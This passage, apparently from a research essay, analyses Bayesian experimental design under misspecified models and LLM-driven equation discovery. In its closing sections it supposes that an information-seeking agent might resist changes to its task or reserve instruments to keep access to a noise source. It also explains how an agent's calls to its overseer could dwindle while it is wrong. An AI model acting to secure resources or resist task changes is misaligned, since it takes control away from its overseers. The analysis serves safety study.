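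The patient seller's information gain also persists, and unlike the gain from the fair coin, it doesn't shrink over time. The seller's choices always produce evidence against the hypothesis it currently favours, which pulls the odds back towards even. In the long run, its belief in A is between 1/4 and 3/4 about 15% of the time. With σ = 1, its expected gain averages 0.7 bits per unit of time forever, even though the answer to its question contains at most one bit.

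An agent that sought only information would never charge 0 while the other prices were available, but it would have no reason to prefer 1 to −1, because they are equally informative. If it always charged 1, it would settle on B and its information gain would fall to zero. If it chose between them at random, A and B would be equally wrong on average, and its beliefs would wander as they did in the coin example. The steady information gain therefore comes from seeking both information and profit.

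Fudenberg and colleagues did not study an agent that maximises information, so they have not shown that planning further ahead makes such an agent chase noise. The risk is clearer for an agent that gives up immediate reward to learn something useful later. It computes the value of learning by assuming that one of its hypotheses is right, and this assumption affects its choices more the further ahead it plans.

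Fudenberg and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the seller would notice that its beliefs never settle and reconsider its model. First, any run of profits is possible under either hypothesis, so the cycling is improbable under the seller's model but does not strictly contradict it. Second, if the seller eventually tests and rejects its model, their analysis still describes what happens until then. Checking how far its beliefs had moved would shorten that period.

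Cycling also requires that different actions favour different hypotheses. If one hypothesis is closer to the truth for every action, beliefs converge at any level of patience, but they may converge too soon. In another of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one whose average payoff it believes is either high or low. Once it chooses the safe option, it gets no more evidence about the risky one, so it never goes back. If the risky option's real average is closer to the high figure, the agent may stay with it forever, but an unlucky start can still make it switch permanently to the safe option.

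Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) later proved that beliefs and actions converge in certain models where both can vary continuously and a single number summarises the agent's beliefs. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* shows that the key to predicting an agent's behaviour is how often it has taken each action. A generalised differential equation describes how these frequencies change over time, including for agents that never settle.

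### Measuring in the wrong places

A wrong model can also mislead a program when there is no noise to attract it. Suppose a program fits a straight line to a relationship that is really the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x², and can measure y at any x from −4 to 4. For a straight line, the most informative measurements are at the two ends. With enough of them, the program arrives at y = −7 + 2x, which is correct at both ends and too low everywhere else. This line's average squared error over the range is 34.1, compared with 5.7 for the best straight line. The program doesn't discover the problem, because under its model the ends remain the most informative places to measure, whatever it observes there.

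Tang and colleagues use a similar curve and analyse errors of this kind. Let b be the gap between the best hypothesis in the class and the truth at a given input, and e the gap between the program's prediction and that best hypothesis. Averaged over the inputs where the program will have to make predictions, the squared error is

average of b² + average of e² + 2 × average of (b × e)

The first term depends only on the model class. The second grows when the program measures in places unlike those where it must predict, and this term accounts for the whole difference of 28.4 between the two lines above. The third can be negative, because the two gaps partly cancel where they have opposite signs. Tang and colleagues call this de-amplification. If the model class contains the truth, b is zero and only the second term remains.

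Their criterion, R-IDeA, multiplies the expected information gain by two factors. The first is higher when the chosen inputs, as a group, resemble those on which the program will have to make predictions. The second is meant to favour inputs where the two gaps are likely to cancel. To find these inputs, the program trains a second model to fit the same data but predict differently from the first, and favours inputs where the two models' predictions differ most.

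They tested the criterion on three problems. In the first, the program fitted a straight line to the curve using ten measurements. Ordinary Bayesian design led to worse predictions than choosing inputs at random, and still did when they added a cubic term to the curve. R-IDeA did better than random choice in both cases. With a correct model, all the methods did about equally well.

In the second problem, the program had to locate two sound sources from 30 measurements of loudness. It assumed that the sources were two and a half times their real strength and that the background was a quarter of its real level. With ordinary design, the prediction error rose slightly as the program collected more data. The third problem was to choose when to take ten blood samples in the 24 hours after a dose of a drug. The program wrongly assumed that the body absorbed the drug at two different rates. R-IDeA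 gave the lowest error on both problems in the main comparison. But with some other settings it did worse than random choice on both, and Tang and colleagues have no automatic way to choose them.

These experiments tested how well the criterion works when estimates are biased. The models left out a term or had the wrong constants, but none of the available measurements was a noisy distractor, a source of pure noise.

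### Giving less weight to suspicious results

The next approach changes how the program learns from each result as well as how it chooses experiments. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss, a number that measures how badly a hypothesis fits the data:

new belief in h ∝ P(h) × exp(−ω × loss of h)

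If the loss is the surprisal in nats, this is the tempered posterior again, with ω as the power. Other losses give less weight to observations far from the program's expected value. For example, one multiplies an observation's influence by 1 / (1 + d²/c²), where d is its distance from that value and c is a chosen width. An observation three widths away then has a tenth of the normal influence.

Their criterion, the Gibbs expected information gain, measures how far these new beliefs would move from the prior. It averages over possible outcomes, using the same loss to give less weight to those the program would discount when updating its beliefs. This makes the program less likely to choose an experiment because of results it would later discount.

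In one demonstration, a program had to find two objects on a plane by measuring the strength of their signals at points it chose. With clean data, both the ordinary criterion and the new one led it to measure close to the objects. When some readings were corrupted, the program using the ordinary criterion behaved much like an agent distracted by noise. It misjudged which areas to explore, wasted many measurements and failed to locate both objects, while the program using the new criterion found both.

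Barlas and colleagues tested the method on four problems, running each with a correct model, with outliers, and with the wrong kind of noise. On the drug problem, the program had only five measurements, and half could be outliers. The method often predicted best when the model was wrong, but it predicted worse than ordinary design when the model was right, because it learned more slowly. In the search for the two objects, it did better than ordinary design with outliers, but ordinary design did well when the noise differed only slightly from what the program assumed.

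They also combined the new way of updating with the ordinary way of choosing experiments. This did worse than their full method on the drug problem with a wrong model and on the object search with outliers, so the choice of experiments contributed to the improvement. But they set ω separately for each problem, from 0.2 to 1, and chose a low value for the drug problem because they knew outliers were common. An experimenter with no data yet would not know this. They say that few methods exist for choosing ω before collecting data.

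Of the three approaches, this one comes closest to testing attraction to noise, because the corrupted readings changed where the program looked. But every reading could give some information about the objects, so the program had no source of pure noise to choose. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the new criterion would make a program leave a screen of random noise.

### Planning for the worst case

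The maximin approach is to choose the experiment that would be most informative in the worst case. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a game in which the experimenter chooses a way of picking experiments, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the data-generating process that makes the information gain as small as possible.

If the opponent can choose any process, it can make the results independent of whatever the experimenter wants to know. A drug trial would then produce the same spread of results whether or not the drug worked. The opponent can do this to every experiment, so the worst-case gain is always zero and can't help the experimenter choose between experiments. Abdulsamad and colleagues therefore limit the KL divergence between the opponent's process and the experimenter's model.

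With this limit, the best way to update turns out to be a tempered posterior with a power α between 0 and 1. Earlier methods introduced the power as a repair, but here it follows from the game. A tighter limit on the opponent brings α closer to 1, where the criterion is the ordinary expected gain. As α goes to 0, the robust gain of every experiment goes to 0 too. For α near 1, and with everything in nats,

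robust gain ≈ expected gain − (1 − α)/2 × variance of ln(posterior / prior)

The criterion therefore penalises experiments whose information gain varies a lot between outcomes, but this penalty doesn't single out noise. The variance is roughly twice the expected gain both for the fair coin with the hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4 and for a quantity that the agent has measured several times with a correct model, so the penalty reduces both scores in about the same proportion.

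Abdulsamad and colleagues simulated 10,000 experiments for each of two problems. In the first, the program fitted a straight line and assumed bell-curve noise, but the real noise had more extreme values. With the best experiments for each α, the typical error in the estimated parameters was 0.257 for ordinary design and 0.247 at α = 0.056. This gain is small compared with the gain from choosing experiments well, since random choice with ordinary updating had an error of 0.682.

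The second problem was an A/B test, in which the program divided 100 people between two versions to estimate both success rates. The results varied more than the program assumed. The maximin criterion reduced the error from 0.106 with ordinary design to 0.071 at α = 0.147, while the lowest error reported for the Gibbs criterion was 0.076. But at this α, the maximin criterion assigned all 100 people to one version. The simulation drew the true success rates from the program's own prior, so relying on the prior for the untested version was safer than it would be in practice.

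They also compared the information gains that the two kinds of program recorded. Ordinary design appeared to gain more, but they call this comparison self-referential because it measures the gains with the model that is in doubt. Their tests checked whether the program's estimates were accurate and its confidence justified when the noise had a different shape from the one its model assumed. The tests, like those of Tang and colleagues, contained no noisy distractor.

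### The coin under the new criteria

Under the Gibbs criterion with surprisal as the loss and ω = 1/2, an agent choosing between the fair coin and the real quantity would, at even odds, expect 0.052 bits from a flip instead of 0.189. Its expected gain from the quantity would stay at ½ log₂(1 + 1/m), because it would have learned less from earlier measurements and so have more left to learn. The coin would therefore be less attractive at first.

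But each flip now multiplies the odds by √3 instead of 3, so heads or tails needs twice the lead to make the odds as lopsided as before, which takes four times as many flips on average. The lower gain per flip partly offsets this, but after a million measurements the agent has flipped the coin 529 times on average, compared with 169 under the ordinary criterion. The maximin criterion with α = 1/2 gives 625 flips if the agent carries its tempered beliefs from one experiment to the next. Both methods make the agent slower to believe either wrong hypothesis, and an undecided agent expects to learn more from another flip.

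R-IDeA could keep the agent away from the coin, but only if someone has specified which predictions matter. If the agent will later have to predict only the quantity, the resemblance factor counts against flipping the coin. If it will have to predict both equally often, the factor favours dividing the experiments equally between them, which would mean far more flips than under the ordinary criterion. None of the three methods adds the hypothesis that the coin is fair, so the agent still has to choose between 1/4 and 3/4.

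## Automated scientists that can add hypotheses

A program could stop choosing between 1/4 and 3/4 if it could add the fair coin to its hypotheses. But first it needs a sign that something is missing, and its existing hypotheses may not provide one. If they all leave out the same mechanism, they predict the same experimental result even when they are all wrong. The expected information gain is then close to zero, and the program stops investigating too soon, rather than staying with noise too long.

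### An experiment that never looks worth doing

*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen with only two experiments. The program models readings from the first as scattered around an unknown value θ, and readings from the second as scattered around zero. It models the noise correctly, with variance σ² in both experiments, but the second experiment's readings actually scatter around a nonzero value, Δ.

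If the program's uncertainty about θ has variance v, its expected gains are

first experiment: ½ log₂(1 + v/σ²)

second experiment: 0

Each reading of the first experiment makes v smaller, but v never reaches zero, so a program that maximises expected gain always chooses the first experiment and never runs the second. With a flat prior on θ, the expected gain from the next reading is 0.0007 bits after 1,000 readings and less than a millionth of a bit after a million. If Δ were ten times σ, a single reading of the second experiment would expose the error.

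The proof assumes a greedy program, but planning further ahead would not help, because under the program's model, no number of readings from the second experiment would provide information about θ. Tests that compare predictions with observations would not help either, because the program predicts the first experiment correctly and collects no other data. An occasional experiment chosen at random would reveal the problem.

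### Testing a whole class at once

Ma and colleagues built a program that looks for experiments whose results its current class of models could not explain. It considers pairs of a change to the model and an experiment that would show whether the change is needed. The change might add a saturation effect, an outside force, a delay or a hidden variable. To score each pair, the program assumes that the change is right and measures how well the current class could still reproduce the results.

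The imitation must use the same parameter values for all the experiments. Suppose the current class treats two instruments as reading the same unknown quantity, but the second reads 2σ higher. If a fraction w of the readings comes from the first instrument, the score is 2w(1 − w) nats per reading. If all the readings come from one instrument, the score is zero, because the program can adjust its estimate of the quantity to fit them. An equal split gives 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits. When Ma and colleagues let the program adjust the parameters separately for each experiment, the share of mechanisms it found fell from 89.5% to 70.5%.

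A high score only selects an experiment. To decide whether to abandon the class, the program uses the results:

E = probability that the alternative gave to the results / probability that the best-fitting member of the current class gives to them

The comparison favours the current class, because the alternative must predict each result in advance while the current class is fitted to the results afterwards. If the class contains the true process, its best fit gives the results at least as much probability as the true process does. E is therefore never larger than the probability the alternative gives the results divided by the probability the true process gives them. That ratio starts at 1 and has an expected change of zero, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1/40. The program rejects its first class when E reaches 40, its second at 120 and its third at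 240. These thresholds keep the total chance of ever rejecting a correct class at or below 5%.

The test would work on the fair coin. Suppose the current class contains only the probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 for heads, and the alternative gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every flip. Half of all runs would reject the class by flip 36. On the coin that alternates between heads and tails, the test would need 26 flips to reject the class with this alternative, but only six with one that predicted the alternation with 99% confidence. That second alternative would rarely lead to a rejection on the fair coin. The agent can't distinguish the two coins from its own losses, but it could by testing both alternatives, if someone or something proposes them.

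### How often the program found the missing mechanism

Ma and colleagues trained the program on 2,000 simulated systems and tested it on 400 others. Each system had a mechanism that could be missing from the starting class, such as an interaction, an outside force or a dependence on the past. The program started with data from eight experiments and could run up to 32 more.

| How the program chose experiments and changes | Mechanisms recovered exactly | Average number of experiments used |
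| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments spread evenly | 47% | 30.9 |
| Experiments on which its candidates disagreed most | 57.75% | 28.7 |
| Changes to the model whenever errors were large | 62% | 25.1 |
| A large fixed library of mechanisms | 77% | 26.8 |
| The class test, with changes and experiments chosen separately | 79.5% | 21.6 |
| The class test, with changes and experiments chosen in pairs | 89.5% | 18.7 |

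The comparison between the last two rows is the cleanest because both methods use the same test, so the difference of ten percentage points can be attributed to choosing changes and experiments together. The gap of almost 32 points between candidate disagreement and the full method has several causes. Two systems in which a language model proposes equations reached 73.5% and 76.25%.

For another 200 systems, Ma and colleagues left the true mechanism out of the list of possible changes. These systems had features the program could not express, such as sudden switches or certain kinds of memory. The program rejected its model class in 92.5% of these systems and correctly reported in 88% that none of the available changes was sufficient. It accepted a wrong model in 5.5%. The method that chose changes and experiments separately reported the problem in 70% and accepted a wrong model in 14%. When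 the starting class was sufficient, the full method made an unnecessary change in only 1.9% of cases.

These results show that a program can detect a gap in its hypotheses, at least in simulated systems with bell-curve noise. Stronger noise made recovery harder, and at the highest noise level plotted, the program's success rate was 71% of its rate without noise. But the main experiments did not give the program a wrong noise model, and none of the changes it can make alters the noise.

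A class that underestimates the noise is wrong, so the guarantee against false rejection no longer applies. If the true variance is four times the assumed one, an alternative with the right variance gains about 1.2 bits per reading. Five readings would be enough to reject the class, and a standard experiment in the study produced 64. An alternative with a useless new mechanism might also win, because uncertainty about the mechanism's strength widens its predictions, and wider predictions fit the extra noise better. In the regressions of Grünwald and van Ommen, disagreement between hypotheses substituted for noise in the same way. A result from Ma and colleagues suggests the width of the predictions matters. When they used alternatives whose predictions were not properly calibrated, unnecessary changes rose from 1.9% to 5.9%.

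### Language models that propose new laws

A fixed list of changes limits what such a program can discover. Two other systems from 2026 have a language model write new equations instead. One is the Model Discovery Agent (MDA), which Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, describes. The other is Bayesian Model Discovery (BMD), from Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*. Both repeat the same basic steps:

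1. A language model proposes equations that might describe the system.
2. An ordinary numerical program fits their parameters and calculates how strongly the data support each equation.
3. The numerical program chooses the next experiment, using expected information gain or an approximation to it.
4. The new result goes into the data, and the language model may receive a report on where the current equations fit badly.

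MDA requests new equations only when the best current one has a median error above a threshold. BMD requests three every round and keeps the 12 equations that the data support best.

This difference matters in the example with two experiments. MDA's errors in the first experiment would be small, so its check would never trigger a search for a new equation, whereas BMD would keep generating proposals. If one proposal allowed a non-zero average in the second experiment, the equations' predictions would differ there and the experiment would become worth running. Neither paper tests this case, but it suggests that regular proposals protect better against losing interest too soon.

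Adding hypotheses clearly helps when the initial list is too short. Murphy tested MDA on 57 simulated enzyme reactions, starting from nine known rate laws that covered only nine of the reactions. After 15 measurements, the version with a language model passed an accuracy test 33 percentage points more often than a version restricted to the nine laws. The difference was 40 points for the 48 reactions that the laws didn't cover. Both versions always passed on the other nine, so the extra candidates did no visible harm there.

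Yuh and colleagues tested BMD on four sets of simulated problems in chemistry, physics, ecology and other fields. On all four, its final prediction error was lower than those of a language model that predicted directly and earlier language-model agents. In one run, the true equation joined the list of candidates only after nine observations. It became the best-supported candidate, lost that position for a while and then regained it.

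They also tested the numerical part separately. In 217 runs, they gave each method the same 20 observations and 12 equations, one of them true. The numerical program chose the true equation 184 times and the language model 172 times. The language model did better on one set of physics problems, choosing correctly in 63 of 70 runs against 55 for the numerical program.

### Each new hypothesis can reopen the question

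The limit on total information gain assumes that the agent's prior covers all its hypotheses from the start. The limit would still hold if a language model only helped the agent find hypotheses that already had a share of the prior. MDA and BMD instead divide all the probability among the equations on the current list and reserve none for equations that haven't been proposed yet. By default, each new equation gets the same prior weight as the old ones, so a question that looked settled can become uncertain again. With 12 equations on the list, the uncertainty about which is right is at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, and new equations can restore some of it in any round.

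A new equation has to fit the old data, but on noise this is a weak test if the language model can try many rules. Suppose an agent has watched 20 flips of a fair coin and correctly concluded that the probability of heads is 1/2. A language model then proposes rules that each predict the flips with 75% confidence. About 2% of such rules will match at least 15 of the 20 flips by chance. If it tries 90 unrelated rules, the number BMD requests over 30 rounds, the chance that at least one matches that well is 85%.

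With equal prior weights, the agent favours a rule that matches 15 flips over the fair coin by about 14 to 1. The rule predicts later flips no better than any other rule, so it loses this lead after about 18 flips on average. By then the language model may have found another such rule. The agent would record information gain each time, much like the program that kept replacing its refuted deterministic rules. A language model that can read the flips before it writes its rules would probably need far fewer attempts.

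This example is an inference. None of the main benchmarks in either paper includes a source of pure noise, so the results don't show how often this would happen. The example does show what a remedy has to do.

One remedy is to penalise complexity. In the chemistry experiments, MDA scores equations with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = N × ln(average squared error) + C × ln N

Here N is the number of measurements and C is the number of parameters, and a lower score is better. With 25 measurements, the penalty for each extra parameter is about 2.3 bits of evidence. A useless term with one parameter would improve the fit enough to offset this penalty by chance about 7% of the time. If the language model tried 20 unrelated terms of this kind, the chance that at least one would do so is about 78%. In the neuron experiments, MDA's main version adds a further penalty of 2 nats (2.9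 bits) per parameter. Adding that penalty here would reduce the 78% chance to about 13%.

Penalties of this kind apply to the parameters in an equation, but not to the number of equations the program has tried. A 75% rule about coin flips has no free parameters, so these penalties would not affect it. One could instead penalize each proposal according to its place in the sequence. If the prior odds of the jth proposal against the fair coin were 1 to j(j + 1), the 90th proposal would start 13 bits behind, and a lucky match on 15 of 20 flips would recover only 3.8 of them.

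Another safeguard is to judge a proposal only by data collected after it appeared. A rule written to fit the last 20 flips would then get no credit for fitting them. Murphy suggests this for one part of MDA, because the language model can choose narrow ranges for an equation's parameters after seeing the data, which inflates the equation's apparent support. Ma and colleagues apply a similar principle to whole classes. They allow all the old data to be used to fit a new class's parameters, but make the evidence in that class's own test start from zero.

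### What the systems assume about noise

A good noise model would also stop many of these false discoveries. In BMD's chemistry experiments, the program learns a separate noise level for each equation from the data. If a source returned only noise of roughly the assumed shape, an equation with a constant average could describe it. The expected gain would then fall, except for any gain that new proposals added.

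But Yuh and colleagues fix the shape of the noise for each task, and the language model can't change it. In the chemistry experiments, each equation also has the same relative noise under all conditions. If one kind of measurement were really noisier than another, no equation on the list could be right. The results might then resemble those of Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions, whose models made the same kind of mistake. BMD would also report the unexplained errors to the language model and ask it for equations that fit better. Yuh and colleagues do not test such a case.

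MDA's trigger for new equations has a related weakness. In chemistry, MDA uses a median error of 5% to decide whether it can shrink its list. If the trigger used the same threshold, even the true equation would exceed it once the noise had a standard deviation above about 7.4%, and MDA would keep requesting new equations until it reached its limit on additions. The simulated chemical measurements had only 1% noise, so the true equation would stay well below the threshold.

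In chemistry, MDA also measures how far apart the equations' predictions are without dividing by the noise. Suppose two equations differ by 10% everywhere and the noise is 1% of the reaction rate. Measurements at rates of 1 and 10 are then equally informative, but MDA's score is 100 times higher for the second. Murphy describes the score as a stand-in for expected information gain. In this example, it would favour the experiments with the largest noise in absolute terms, although they would still be informative.

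The chemistry simulator computes the random error in each measurement from the experimental conditions, so repeating a measurement returns exactly the same number. Yuh and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the assumption of independent noise in BMD's calculations. Under that assumption, repeating a measurement 25 times would make the estimated rate appear five times as precise, even though the repeats added no information.

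Murphy's neuron experiments give the most direct evidence about a wrong noise model. A nerve cell fires when channels in its membrane open and close. Each channel does so at random, so the cell's behaviour is noisy even if the measurements are perfect. In one test, the task was to decide whether a cell had an extra type of current. A program that ignored the channels' randomness preferred the wrong answer when the cell had about 1,000 channels or fewer. A program that simulated the randomness chose correctly at every noise level shown.

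The full comparison covered six cell types. Given the same candidate equations and data, the versions of MDA with random channels predicted new experiments much better than those without. But Murphy told the program how many channels there were and how noisy the measurements were, so the results show that a correct noise model helps, not whether a language model could have discovered one.

### Oversight that is meant to fade

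Some safety arguments depend on a system running out of things to learn. The clearest case is BoMAI, an agent designed by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, which hands control to a human mentor whenever it explores. It works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only its reward in the current episode, which ends if the door opens. As its expected information gain falls, it should hand over control less often.

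The limit on the agent's exploration no longer applies if its hypotheses leave out the true world or the mentor's true way of acting. Suppose a simplified version watches one flip of a fair coin per episode, allows only 1/4 and 3/4 as the probability of heads, and calls its mentor with a probability equal to the expected information gain in bits. It would call the mentor about 55 times in the first 10,000 episodes and about 560 times in the first million. The theorem would otherwise limit the sum of the squared probabilities of calling the mentor, but here that sum would be about 7 after 10,000 episodes and 70 after a million, and it would keep growing.

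The calls would still become rarer in this case. If the agent instead assumed that a constant temperature was drifting, with the step size of 0.1 used earlier, it would call its mentor in 7.6% of episodes forever. This would take up a lot of the mentor's time, but a human would be in control whenever the agent explored.

Stopping too soon seems more dangerous. An agent in the position of Ma and colleagues' program could expect to learn almost nothing from its mentor while it was wrong about something it had never observed. It would then act alone on that wrong model. Its calls to the mentor would dwindle, just as the theorem predicts for an agent that has learned the truth, so its operators could not tell the two cases apart by the number of calls.

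Occasional random calls would give the operators some protection, for the same reason that a random experiment would help the program with two experiments. But the calls would have to continue indefinitely, and BoMAI's design is attractive because oversight can become rare.

### Recommending experiments and securing them

Another proposal for safe AI avoids giving the system goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world rather than act in it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions. Both keep track of their uncertainty. Such a system could also suggest the experiments whose results would best distinguish between the theories it considers plausible.

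A theory that the system never generates has no effect on these suggestions. If all its theories shared a gap, the system could be too confident and fail to suggest the experiment that would reveal the gap. If the theories were wrong about noise, it could recommend measuring the noise repeatedly. These errors would waste experiments and produce wrong answers, which could do harm if people relied on them. But the people running the laboratory could refuse the next experiment, and their refusal would not obstruct any goal of the system.

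An agent that seeks information for itself may be able to affect how many experiments it gets. If it expects to learn a lot from a source, it has a reason to protect its access to that source, for example by reserving instruments or resisting a change to its task. None of the studies above tested whether agents do this. The strength of the agent's reason to protect its access would depend on what it expects to learn, which can be very different from what it later records.

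The agent that allows only 1/4 and 3/4 would have little reason to secure more flips, because it never expects more than one bit from all future flips together. With the screen of a million random pixels, it would expect a large but finite amount from all future frames, about 17,000 bits after watching 10,000 frames. BMD's forecasts would be modest too, since the program calculates them from its current list without accounting for the equations that the language model will add later.

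Other mistakes lead to forecasts without limit, as they do for the agent that treats every possible sequence of flips as a hypothesis and the one that assumes a constant temperature is drifting. If such agents planned far ahead and could influence their surroundings, they would highly value permanent access to noise.

Training can have the same effect. Many curious neural-network agents learn which actions to take from the rewards they have received, rather than from forecasts based on their hypotheses. If the reward were recorded information gain, an agent could learn that a noise source keeps yielding reward, even if its hypotheses predicted little gain each time. Ma and colleagues' program has less incentive to develop this habit, because they trained it to make accurate predictions and penalized it for complex models and for every experiment.

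MDA and BMD fall between an adviser and an agent of this kind. They choose the next experiment and run it in the simulator without human approval, but they can take no other actions and can't extend their budgets. In the main chemistry tests, MDA stopped after 25 measurements and BMD after 33, regardless of how much information further measurements were expected to provide.
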